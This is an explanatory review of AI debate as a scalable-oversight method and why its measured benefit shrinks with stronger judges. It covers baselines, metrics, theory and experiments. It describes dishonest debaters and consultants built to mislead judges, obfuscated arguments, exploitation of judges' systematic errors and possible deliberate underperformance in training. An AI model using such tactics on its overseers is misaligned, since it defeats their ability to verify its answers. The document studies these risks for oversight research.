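# Why debate between AI models helps less when the judge is stronger

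## Debate, consultancy and direct answering, and how their difference is measured

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than its supervisor. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving useful feedback on work that the person giving the feedback cannot check. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not follow the science cannot tell whether a revision made the report better or worse, and so cannot train the system to improve it.

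Since 2023 several groups have measured how much debate improves a judge's answers. The gain often shrinks when the judge is a stronger model or already knows the subject, and occasionally debate makes the answers worse. Some judges are also too weak to benefit from debate at all. Debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the debaters, so a shrinking gain is not necessarily a problem. Whether it is one depends on why the gain shrinks and how "gain" is defined, because the published figures compare debate with quite different things.

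### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, began with how hard different tasks are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. Answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice are harder still to supervise. For those, they proposed training one system to point out the flaws in another's answer, and letting the other respond.

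In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and the other agent loses. The debates are used for training, so the system can later answer questions without debating.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle, rather than compare every destination. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical bet. They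 also draw an analogy with complexity theory for ideal players.

### One question, five procedures

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about a short story in which a family travels through space. The debate is about whether they are travelling together as missionaries who want to colonise new planets or to make money. The debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot. Suppose, for illustration, that the missionary answer is right.

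Under direct answering, the judge gets the question and the two answers but no help, so its choice is close to a guess when it can't read the story.

In a debate, one model argues for each answer. The missionary side quotes a character's plan to build up a community, and the money side quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. Each side then reads the other's opening and replies. The missionary side calls the grandfather's remark a personal grievance, and the money side objects that the plan is about having more children, not colonising. The judge reads all four speeches and chooses an answer.

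Assigned consultancy uses only one of the two models, called the consultant, and a coin flip decides which answer it must defend. Half the time, the judge therefore hears a case for the wrong answer and nothing against it. In most versions the judge can ask the consultant questions, but Arnesen and colleagues left this out. In open consultancy, the consultant reads the story and argues for the answer it prefers.

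Double consultancy brings back the second model, but each model writes its case without seeing the other's, and the judge reads both together. It differs from debate only in that the models can't reply to each other, so Arnesen and colleagues use the difference between the two to measure how much refutation contributes. In their experiment, double consultancy closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate.

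Debaters may speak simultaneously, seeing only earlier rounds, or in sequence, where the second speaker has read the first speaker's argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference between the two orders. They also introduced open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose itself and the opponent defends the remaining answer. In the version of debate used by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees, so the critic can endorse a good answer that the second speaker in an ordinary debate would have to attack.

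### Why assigned consultancy is easy to beat

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training a model on people's ratings of its output. If the raters cannot tell true answers from plausible ones, the training rewards plausibility. Consultancy makes that danger explicit by instructing the model to mislead the judge half of the time. The even split also gives the judge the same starting odds in consultancy as in debate, so the accuracies of the two methods can be compared.

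Comparing debate with assigned consultancy makes debate look better, though, because a judge who believes every assigned consultant scores exactly 50%. If the consultant chooses which answer to defend, the same judge is right as often as the consultant. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the strong model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions with images. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win over assigned consultancy amounts to showing that hearing both sides beats hearing only the wrong side half the time.

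In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argued for a tougher baseline, in which the consultant picks its own side and training rewards it for how convinced the judge ends up. If the consultant can make a more convincing case for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and knows it, then it gets more reward by defending the correct answer, even if it wants to deceive the judge. Assigned consultancy needs the case for the correct answer to be more convincing just to beat chance. For the judge to be right every time, the judge must also know how convincing a correct case should sound.

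Roger's more surprising claim is that open consultancy can beat debate. Suppose the judge is noisy, so that the persuasiveness of the correct case varies around a mean of +ε and that of the incorrect case around −ε, each with a much larger standard deviation σ. A debate compares one draw from each, so if ε is a tenth of σ, the correct side wins only about 56% of the time. An open consultant cannot predict the noise, so its best strategy is always to argue for the side with the higher mean, which is the correct one.

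That model assumes that presenting the two cases side by side does not change how convincing each one is. Roger calls this assumption unrealistic, and Akbir Khan, who had led debate experiments himself, disputed it in the comments. A model can write a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert may accept either argument when hearing it alone, but can compare them when hearing both. Khan argued that *c*<sub>c</sub> is not guaranteed to exceed *c*<sub>i</sub> when there is no opponent, and that where it does not, a scheming consultant who chooses its own side can mislead the judge every time. Roger agreed that debate would probably do better with very capable systems, and said that when this starts to matter is an empirical question.

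Another commenter, who had used the 50/50 split in experiments, defended it on different grounds. If everyone knows that the consultant is right 90% of the time, deferring to it gives 90% accuracy without supervision, and any information that the procedure adds becomes hard to detect. That seems fair for an experiment on whether arguments inform a judge. But someone deciding whether debate is worth running would, in practice, compare it with a model that gives its own best answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens that everyday situation, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, to consultancy.

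Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the name "open consultancy" is used for two procedures. Roger used it for training a consultant to be convincing and then trusting the answer it chooses. Kenton and colleagues didn't train a consultant. They took their existing consultancies, in which the model was assigned an answer to argue for, and kept those where that answer matched the model's own. The judge still ruled on the argument. Results from this untrained version provide little evidence about whether training would push a consultant towards the truth.

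Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to measure how much better an agent does by defending the truth, rather than score the judge. Their measure, the agent score difference, is log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>, where *p*<sub>true</sub> and *p*<sub>false</sub> are the probabilities that the judge gives to the agent's answer when the agent defends the true side and the false side. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. If the judge believes every agent equally, the difference is zero, however often the agents are right. Few debate experiments report this measure, so most of the evidence has to be assessed by comparing the judge's accuracy with baselines.

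### Two gains under one name

"Debate's advantage" can mean its lead in accuracy over consultancy or over direct answering. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, report accuracy under all three methods for two kinds of judge, on questions about stories that the judges could not read.

| Judges | Direct answering | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Gain over direct answering | Gain over consultancy |
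|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 28 points | 22 points |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 28 points | 10 points |

The people were better judges than the models under every procedure. Debate's advantage over consultancy was less than half as large for people as for models, but its advantage over direct answering was the same for both. The same data can therefore suggest that debate helps stronger judges less or that judge strength makes no difference to how much debate helps, depending on the baseline. Because people and models differ in more than strength, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger judge.

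Debate's lead over consultancy can come from the lies the consultant is forced to tell. A lead over direct answering means that the judge did better with the debate than without it, but that baseline can also be unfairly low, because when the experiment uses a hidden text, the unaided judge lacks the evidence that the debaters quote.

### What the judge can see

Hidden-text experiments make the debaters experts by giving them a document that the judge can't see. Michael and colleagues used long science-fiction stories so that nobody could answer from general knowledge, and in 91% of their debates the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. The debaters show the judge short quotations, which the software certifies as genuine. A stronger judge can weigh those quotations better but still can't see the rest of the story.

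In a visible-question experiment, the judge sees the same mathematics problem, program or science question as the debaters and lacks only the skill or knowledge to settle it. A stronger judge can settle it without the debaters. The judge's competence therefore matters far more in these experiments, and it is more important to know what the judge would have answered without a debate. Most of the dispute about strong judges concerns experiments of this sort. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, argue that experimenters cannot separate a debate's effect on accuracy from the judge's existing knowledge unless they know what the judge believed beforehand. One remedy is to add a separate direct-answering condition, but Carro and colleagues instead ask the same judge before and after the debate.

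### Judge capability and the capability gap

Judge capability is how well the judge does the task alone, and the capability gap is how much better the debaters do it. If the debaters solve 90% of a set of problems and the judge solves 60%, the gap is 30 points. Replacing that judge with one who solves 80% cuts the gap to 10 points. If debate then helps less, we can't tell from this experiment whether the cause is the judge's greater skill or the debaters' smaller lead.

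Much of the evidence comes from studies that keep the debater the same and vary the judge. In their main comparison, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and tried four judges. The strongest judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, which left no gap between debater and judge on questions where both saw the same material. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue before every judge. They note that the gap was widest for people and small open models and narrowest for proprietary models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also reports results for different judges advised by the same models.

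Separating the effect of the judge's strength from the effect of the gap between judge and debater requires varying the debaters as well as the judge. A judge at 60% with debaters at 80% has the same 20-point gap as a judge at 70% with debaters at 90%, so comparing those pairs changes the judge's strength but not the gap. Two pairings in Elasky and colleagues happen to come close to this. On programming problems, their Qwen judge solves 65% alone and their gpt-oss judge 59%, and each debater scores just under nine points above its judge. But the pairs come from different model families, which may matter as much as the six-point difference between the judges.

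In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. Judges would then grow stronger over time while remaining weaker than the debaters, a case that experiments with fixed debaters do not cover.

### Four measures

Accuracy is the percentage of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. In assigned consultancy, it is the average of the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer and when the consultant defends a wrong one. A judge who scores 90% in the first case and 30% in the second has an accuracy of 60%. Debate gain is accuracy with debate minus accuracy with the method it is compared to, in percentage points.

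The share of errors removed is that gain divided by the baseline's error rate. If debate lifts one judge from 60% to 80% and another from 90% to 95%, the gains are 20 points and 5, but debate removes half of the errors in both cases. In Khan and colleagues' figures, the gain over consultancy falls from 22 points for model judges to 10 for human judges, but the share of errors removed is nearly the same, at 48% and 45%. Compared with direct answering, debate removes 54% of the model judges' errors and 70% of the human judges', so the stronger judges benefit more by this measure.

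Macro-F1 is used in experiments where the judge marks a proposed answer as correct or incorrect. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of answers rightly given that verdict, divided by the sum of the number given it and the number that should have been given it. Macro-F1 is the simple average of the two F1 scores. If 80 of 100 proposed answers are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of 0.44, because the F1 for "incorrect" is zero. A judge who approves 65 of the correct answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones also has an accuracy of 80%, but a macro-F1 of 0.73. Elasky and colleagues prefer macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, and judges who do so can still score well on accuracy.

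*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced performance gap recovered to evaluate strong models trained on labels from weak ones. It is the strong model's improvement over the weak supervisor, divided by the improvement it would have made if trained on true labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on weak labels and 90% when trained on true ones, the value is 0.5. Zero means the strong model did no better than the supervisor, and one means it did as well with weak labels as with true ones.

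The choice of denominator can make a result look large or small. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems. Its peak accuracy was 72.6% when trained with a judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. They report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge-alone and true-answer results. The same gain of about two points is only about 8% of the errors that remained with a judge alone. These figures measure the trained model's accuracy, whereas most debate experiments measure the judge's.

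### Three explanations for a shrinking gain

The ceiling explanation is that a stronger judge makes fewer errors without debate, so the gain in percentage points falls even if debate still removes the same share of errors. The own-knowledge explanation is that a judge that already has an answer relies on it and gives the arguments little weight, whether or not they are good. The third explanation is a real limit on debate. As the judge approaches the debaters' level, their arguments contain less that the judge could not have worked out alone.

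## What theory predicts when the judge improves

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, helps distinguish the three explanations. Suppose each question has two options, and the judge knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. Working alone, it gets every known question right and half of the others, so it scores 60% when *k* = 0.2 and 90% when *k* = 0.8.

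Now let the judge hear a debate on every question. Where it would have guessed, it picks the right answer with probability *d*. Where it knew the answer, the debate talks it out of that answer with probability *h*. The debate gain over direct answering is then

(1 − *k*)(*d* − ½) − *kh*

The first part is the improvement on guesses. The second is the damage to answers that were already right.

Debate might raise the judge's accuracy from 50% to 80% on questions it would otherwise guess (*d* = 0.8) and never mislead it on questions it knows (*h* = 0). The gain is then 24 points if the judge knows 20% of the answers (*k* = 0.2), but only 6 points if it knows 80% (*k* = 0.8), because it guesses on fewer questions. Debate removes 60% of the judge's errors whatever *k* is. If debate also misleads the judge on one in twenty of the questions it knows (*h* = 0.05), it removes 57.5% of errors at *k*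 = 0.2 but only 20% at *k* = 0.8.

| *k* | Direct answering | Gain, *h* = 0 | Errors removed, *h* = 0 | Gain, *h* = 0.05 | Errors removed, *h* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 24 points | 60% | 23 points | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 15 points | 60% | 12.5 points | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 6 points | 60% | 2 points | 20% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 3 points | 60% | −1.5 points | −30% |

With *h* = 0.05, the gain turns negative once *k* passes about 0.86, where the judge alone is right about 93% of the time. A strong judge has few guesses for debate to improve and many correct answers for it to spoil. The share of errors removed falls well before that point, even though *d* and *h* are the same for every judge in the table, so a falling share doesn't prove that debates have less to offer a stronger judge.

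Real judges also have hunches, a kind of partial knowledge between knowing and guessing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) similarly divides a language model's answers into known and guessed to work out how well the model's agreement with itself could ever reveal its mistakes. The paper notes that partial knowledge makes the share of known answers smaller than the simple calculation implies.

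In the one machine-learning experiment in the 2018 debate proposal, whether the stronger judge gained less from debate depended on the comparison. Irving and colleagues used an image classifier to judge handwritten digits, and two debaters, one honest, took turns revealing single pixels to it. Alone, the classifier was right 48.2% of the time with four random pixels and 59.4% with six. When the liar had to name a digit in advance, debate raised those figures to 85.2% and 88.9%. The six-pixel judge gained less (29.5 points against 37), but debate removed nearly the same share of errors for both (73% against 71%), as expected from a ceiling effect. However, the classifier chose among ten digits when it worked alone and only two in the debate. In a version where it chose among all ten in the debate too, its accuracy rose to 59.7% and 74.4%, and the six-pixel judge gained more (15 points against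 11.5).

### How to tell the explanations apart

If a ceiling effect explains why debate helps a stronger judge less, only *k*, the share of answers the judge already knows, has changed. Harder questions lower *k* and restore the gain. A judge that gains 6 points from debate on a test where it knows 80% of the answers would gain 24 on a test where it knows 20%, as long as the debaters can also handle the harder questions.

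A judge that relies on its own knowledge is harder to model. If it ignores the arguments whenever it knows the answer, it has *h* = 0, but so does a judge that listens carefully and is never fooled. The two differ on questions they would get wrong without the debate. When the first judge would only have been guessing, it uses the arguments, so debate still helps. But when it firmly believes a wrong answer, it keeps that answer however good the debate is.

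If debate has a real limit, *d* itself falls towards the baseline, which is ½ when the alternative is guessing, because the debaters can no longer settle questions that the judge can't. The gain then shrinks even on questions where the judge has no opinion, and harder questions restore it only if they also restore the debaters' lead over the judge.

Overall accuracy is not enough to tell these cases apart. In every row below, the judge gets 90 of 100 questions right on its own, and three of the four rows have the same gain.

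| Case | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling effect only (*d* = 0.8, *h* = 0) | 8 | 2 | 6 points |
| Debate sometimes misleads a judge who knows (*d* = 0.8, *h* = 0.05) | 8 | 6 | 2 points |
| Judge keeps its firm mistakes, which are two-thirds of its errors (*d* = 0.8, *h* = 0) | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2 points |
| Real limit on debate (*d* = 0.6, *h* = 0) | 6 | 4 | 2 points |

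The counts of corrected and lost answers do differ, which is one reason to ask the same judge before and after a debate, as Carro and colleagues did. But guesses can change even without a debate. If a judge with *k* = 0.8 answered the whole test again, it would correct about five of its ten errors and lose about five lucky guesses. Experimenters could avoid this problem by asking the judge each question several times beforehand and selecting the questions where its answers vary. On those questions, debate should still work well under own-knowledge judging (80% in the table's example) but not under a real limit (60%).

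### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key lower the highest score a good judge can reach. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% in the key of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects. If the key of a two-option test were wrong that often, a flawless judge would score 93.3%.

Errors in the answer key affect the measured benefit of debate more than that figure suggests. When a share *w* of the answers in a two-option test are reversed, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2*w*. If *w* is 6.7%, a debate that raises a strong judge's true accuracy from 90% to 96% appears to raise it from 84.6% to 89.8%. The debate removes 60% of the judge's errors but appears to remove only 34%. For a weak judge whose true accuracy rises from 60% to 84%, debate also removes 60% of the errors but appears to remove 50%. Errors in the key alone can therefore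 make debate look less useful to stronger judges, even on the measure meant to correct for a ceiling effect.

The questions that strong models get wrong also tend to have the most suspect answer keys. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions, nearly all chosen because the leading models disagreed or because all twelve models in the study had missed them. A second reviewer, told to defend the published keys, still rejected 125 of them. Dropping those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds suspect labels with a statistical model that allows even the strongest AI models' chance of matching the label to level off below 100%.

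Errors in the answer key don't account for every wrong answer, however. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that models still made real mistakes on fifteen benchmarks that had been relabelled to make a perfect score possible. Some questions are also ambiguous. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates that their strongest judge had got wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They found that in six of them the dishonest debater had won by exploiting an ambiguity in the question.

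### What a perfect debate could decide

The model above takes *d* as given. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, gives a reason to think *d* could be high even for a weak judge.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one adviser gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can also handle NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, as a completed sudoku is. With two debaters who take turns, the judge can solve more problems with each added round. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a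 polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The proof uses the fact that one can write any PSPACE problem as a game in which Alice and Bob take turns and a simple test at the end decides who wins. The answer to the problem is yes exactly when Alice can win however Bob plays, so if the answer is no, Bob can always stop her. The judge only has to run the final test.

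Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, so she claims 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that too. After six splits, she has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. The judge notices that 91 is 7 times 13, and Bob wins.

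Each split halves the range, so a judge with time for 30 checks can referee a count of the primes up to about a billion, though it could test only 30 numbers alone. A judge with time for 40 checks could test 40 numbers alone and referee a count up to about a trillion. (These figures ignore the extra time it takes to test larger numbers.) The better judge therefore gains more from debate if the questions get harder too, but it gains less on a fixed test. If the only question is how many primes there are up to 40, the stronger judge can check every number itself, while the weaker one still needs the debaters. The theory therefore predicts that the gain from debate will vanish on a fixed test as the judge improves, so seeing it vanish there is little evidence about harder questions.

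Irving and colleagues gave their debaters unlimited computing power and called the results "analogies only". Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a more practical version. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's work grows with log *T*, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow. They describe a researcher who asks a model to review the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn. One model does the review, and another objects to, say, the exclusion of one study. People then only have to judge whether that study was flawed. This works when a person could, in principle, have checked the whole review.

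A dishonest debater can quickly produce a long argument whose flaw the honest debater can't find in any reasonable time. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, avoid it for questions that break down into parts in a stable way. Suppose that a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, one mistake would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues' rules let Bob win by showing that her argument is that fragile.

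In their protocol, the debaters break a claim down through several levels, and the judge rules only on the last piece. If the chance of catching a lie is one in four at each level, the number of debates needed to catch it reliably grows about fourfold with each added level. A stronger judge could rule on larger pieces, so debate would need fewer levels and therefore fewer debates. A comparison of accuracy would not show this benefit.

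### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge must read. It uses a measure called debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, counting the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well.

In their main construction, Alice writes out a whole computation as a circuit of logic gates, with the value of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, then the output of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. More generally, they proved that for anything an efficient debate can decide, the judge only needs to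 read a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least about 20 bits.

The judge in this construction only has to check one AND or OR gate. Once it can do that without error, *d* is 1 and can't rise further, so extra skill only lets the judge answer more questions without a debate. But the verdict depends on that single check, so a judge that gets one gate in ten wrong will get about one debate in ten wrong. The number of bits also measures how much the judge reads, not how much it understands. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as little checking, and what changes when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't exploit.

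### What current experiments lack

The theorems assume that the judge makes no mistakes on the final check, and good debating doesn't help a judge who can't follow that step. Kenton and colleagues looked at twelve debates that their strongest judge got wrong on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. In eleven of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly.

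Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because debaters can learn to exploit them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute proposes letting one debater overrule the judge's answers on a small fraction of questions, so that the other wins only if her argument survives that many errors. It is hard to decide which set of questions to measure that fraction on. Trained debaters may steer the judge towards strange questions that it would never normally see, where it may make errors more often. A judge's accuracy on ordinary questions without debate may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy at the end of such a debate.

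The debaters in these experiments also fall short of perfect play. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, most wrong verdicts were largely the fault of the debater with the correct answer, usually because it chose poor quotations. Michael and colleagues, who used skilled human debaters, found that the honest side could have made better use of the story in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. Low values of *d* in such experiments may therefore reflect weak debaters rather than a limit on debate itself. Training is meant to improve the debaters, although *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has to assume that the models don't deliberately underperform during training.

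Earlier theory mostly assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides, but in practice they have to learn this from its verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines this learning problem. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answer after each attempt, its error rate can settle at the rate at which those answers are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that this can fail in debate, because for some problems each wrong verdict leads to several wrong answers from the learner, with no upper limit on how many. They also argue that an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from facts it has learned than from computing power. If so, theorems about a judge with limited computing time are an imperfect guide to a judge with limited knowledge.

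### A floor as well as a ceiling

Real judges make mistakes, so there may be a level of ability below which debate doesn't work. Irving and colleagues raised this possibility in 2018, and Irving and Askell (2019) developed it in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* by describing debate as an amplifier. A good judge can follow an argument it couldn't have thought of, and it can correct a bias once someone points it out. A bad judge accepts whatever confirms its bias, so the debaters learn to make arguments that confirm it, and the result is worse than having no debate. In the model, *d* is then below ½.

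Irving and Askell admitted that this threshold was "only intuition". The region between failure and success might be very wide, and the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. Judges may also sometimes fail because of the debate procedure rather than a lack of ability. In an informal trial about theoretical computer science, several laypeople sided with the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. Irving and Askell responded by letting a judge ask questions during the next debate.

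The same article also implies an upper limit on the judge's knowledge. Irving and Askell's conditions for a useful experiment include a judge who doesn't know the answer at the start and debaters who know more than the judge, since otherwise "asking direct questions is enough".

If *d* has both a floor and a ceiling, the gain from debate rises and then falls as the judge improves. Suppose *h* = 0 and *d* is 0.5 up to *k* = 0.2, rises steadily to 0.8 at *k* = 0.5, and stays there. The gain is then zero at *k* = 0.2, about 10 points at 0.35, 15 points at 0.5, 6 points at 0.8, and zero again when the judge knows everything. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) assume that skill at oversight games has a similar floor and ceiling. It is flat for players too weak for the task and flat again once extra ability adds nothing.

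*d* does seem to rise with the judge's ability. Applying the model to the hidden-text results of Khan and colleagues, and assuming that *h* is zero, gives a *d* of about 0.76 for the language-model judges and 0.85 for the human judges. Elasky and colleagues found gains over consultancy only in their more capable pairings of judge and debater. Two experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about stronger judges and both be right, if one used judges below the peak and the other used judges above it. To find the peak, an experiment needs to test at least three judges of different ability on the same questions, and it will still miss the peak if all the judges are on the same side of it.

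## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source text

Most hidden-text experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. A question counts as hard if most annotators got it wrong after 45 seconds with the text but annotators with unlimited time got it right. Debate researchers mostly pick questions about old science-fiction stories. They also keep only two of the four options, the correct answer and the wrong answer that careful readers found most tempting.

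A judge that can't see the story knows almost none of the answers, however capable it is. In the simple model, *k* is near zero for weak and strong judges alike, so a stronger judge shouldn't have less to gain from debate over direct answering. A judge that remembers the story would be an exception, and Michael and colleagues warn that GPT-4 has probably seen these public-domain stories in training.

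### Early results

The first experiments let judges see the story but gave them too little time to read it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters and pick one to three short supporting excerpts. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the excerpts and arguments as well. On questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments.

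The excerpts made judges more accurate, but the arguments didn't improve accuracy further. In a follow-up survey, workers who said they had read the excerpts were more accurate than those who said they hadn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needs each side to answer the other, which their writers had not done. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments, but judges were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

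Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story, and they let the debates run longer. Their 19 participants, 12 from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to stop. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters of the story per turn, and an average debate revealed only 3.5% of it. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after assigned consultancy. Nearly all judges started close to even odds, so debate probably raised their accuracy by more than 30 percentage points over direct answering.

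When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its lead over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. The lead disappeared because GPT-4 was less persuasive when defending a wrong answer. It fooled the judge only 13% of the time as a consultant, compared with 40% for human consultants. The judges came from the same pool in both cases, so debate's gain over consultancy can change substantially even when the judges' ability stays the same.

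In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), versions of Claude 2 served as both debaters and judge. Each debater gave one speech without seeing its opponent's, so the procedure was closer to double consultancy than to debate. The judge scored 73.1% with the speeches, while a "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored 67.2%. These questions were easier to guess than the hard ones in other experiments. Training both judges on the correct answers to other questions raised the score with speeches to 77.7% and left the blind judge at 67.0%. The judge had become better at weighing speeches without learning anything about the stories behind the new questions, and its lead over the blind judge grew from about 6 points to 11. Radhakrishnan did not compare this procedure with consultancy.

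### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debate itself. It wrote sixteen versions of each speech, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which, like the judge, couldn't see the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. A consultant got 300 words per speech, so the judge read up to 900 words under either procedure. Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only the quotations that software had matched exactly to the story.

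Models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. Concessions make debate look more accurate than it is, because the judge only has to notice which side conceded. Khan and colleagues found that giving the dishonest side the most tempting wrong answer reduced concessions, since a long story usually contains something that seems to support such an answer. They also tuned the instructions to maximise each debater's wins rather than the judge's accuracy, so that conceding would count against a debater.

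With these debaters, debate raised accuracy by 28 points over direct answering for both kinds of judge, to 76% for model judges and 88% for human judges. Debate beat consultancy by 22 points for model judges but only 10 for human judges. However, it removed nearly the same share of consultancy's errors for both, as would be expected from a ceiling effect.

Another way to measure the gain from debate is as a share of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of its gap. For people, Khan and colleagues used the 89% that QuALITY's annotators scored with unlimited time. They expected people to do at least that well on the questions in their study, which they had filtered more strictly. If so, debate closed between 70% and 97% of the gap for human judges, which means the better judges gained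 more by this measure.

### What comparing people with models cannot show

The model judges scored only 54% after consultancy, barely better than chance. Arnesen and colleagues point out that GPT-4-Turbo sided with the strongest of these consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees with an assigned consultant 90% of the time can't score above 60%, because even if it accepts every right answer, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones. Much of the 22-point gain therefore comes from how readily this judge believes a single adviser.

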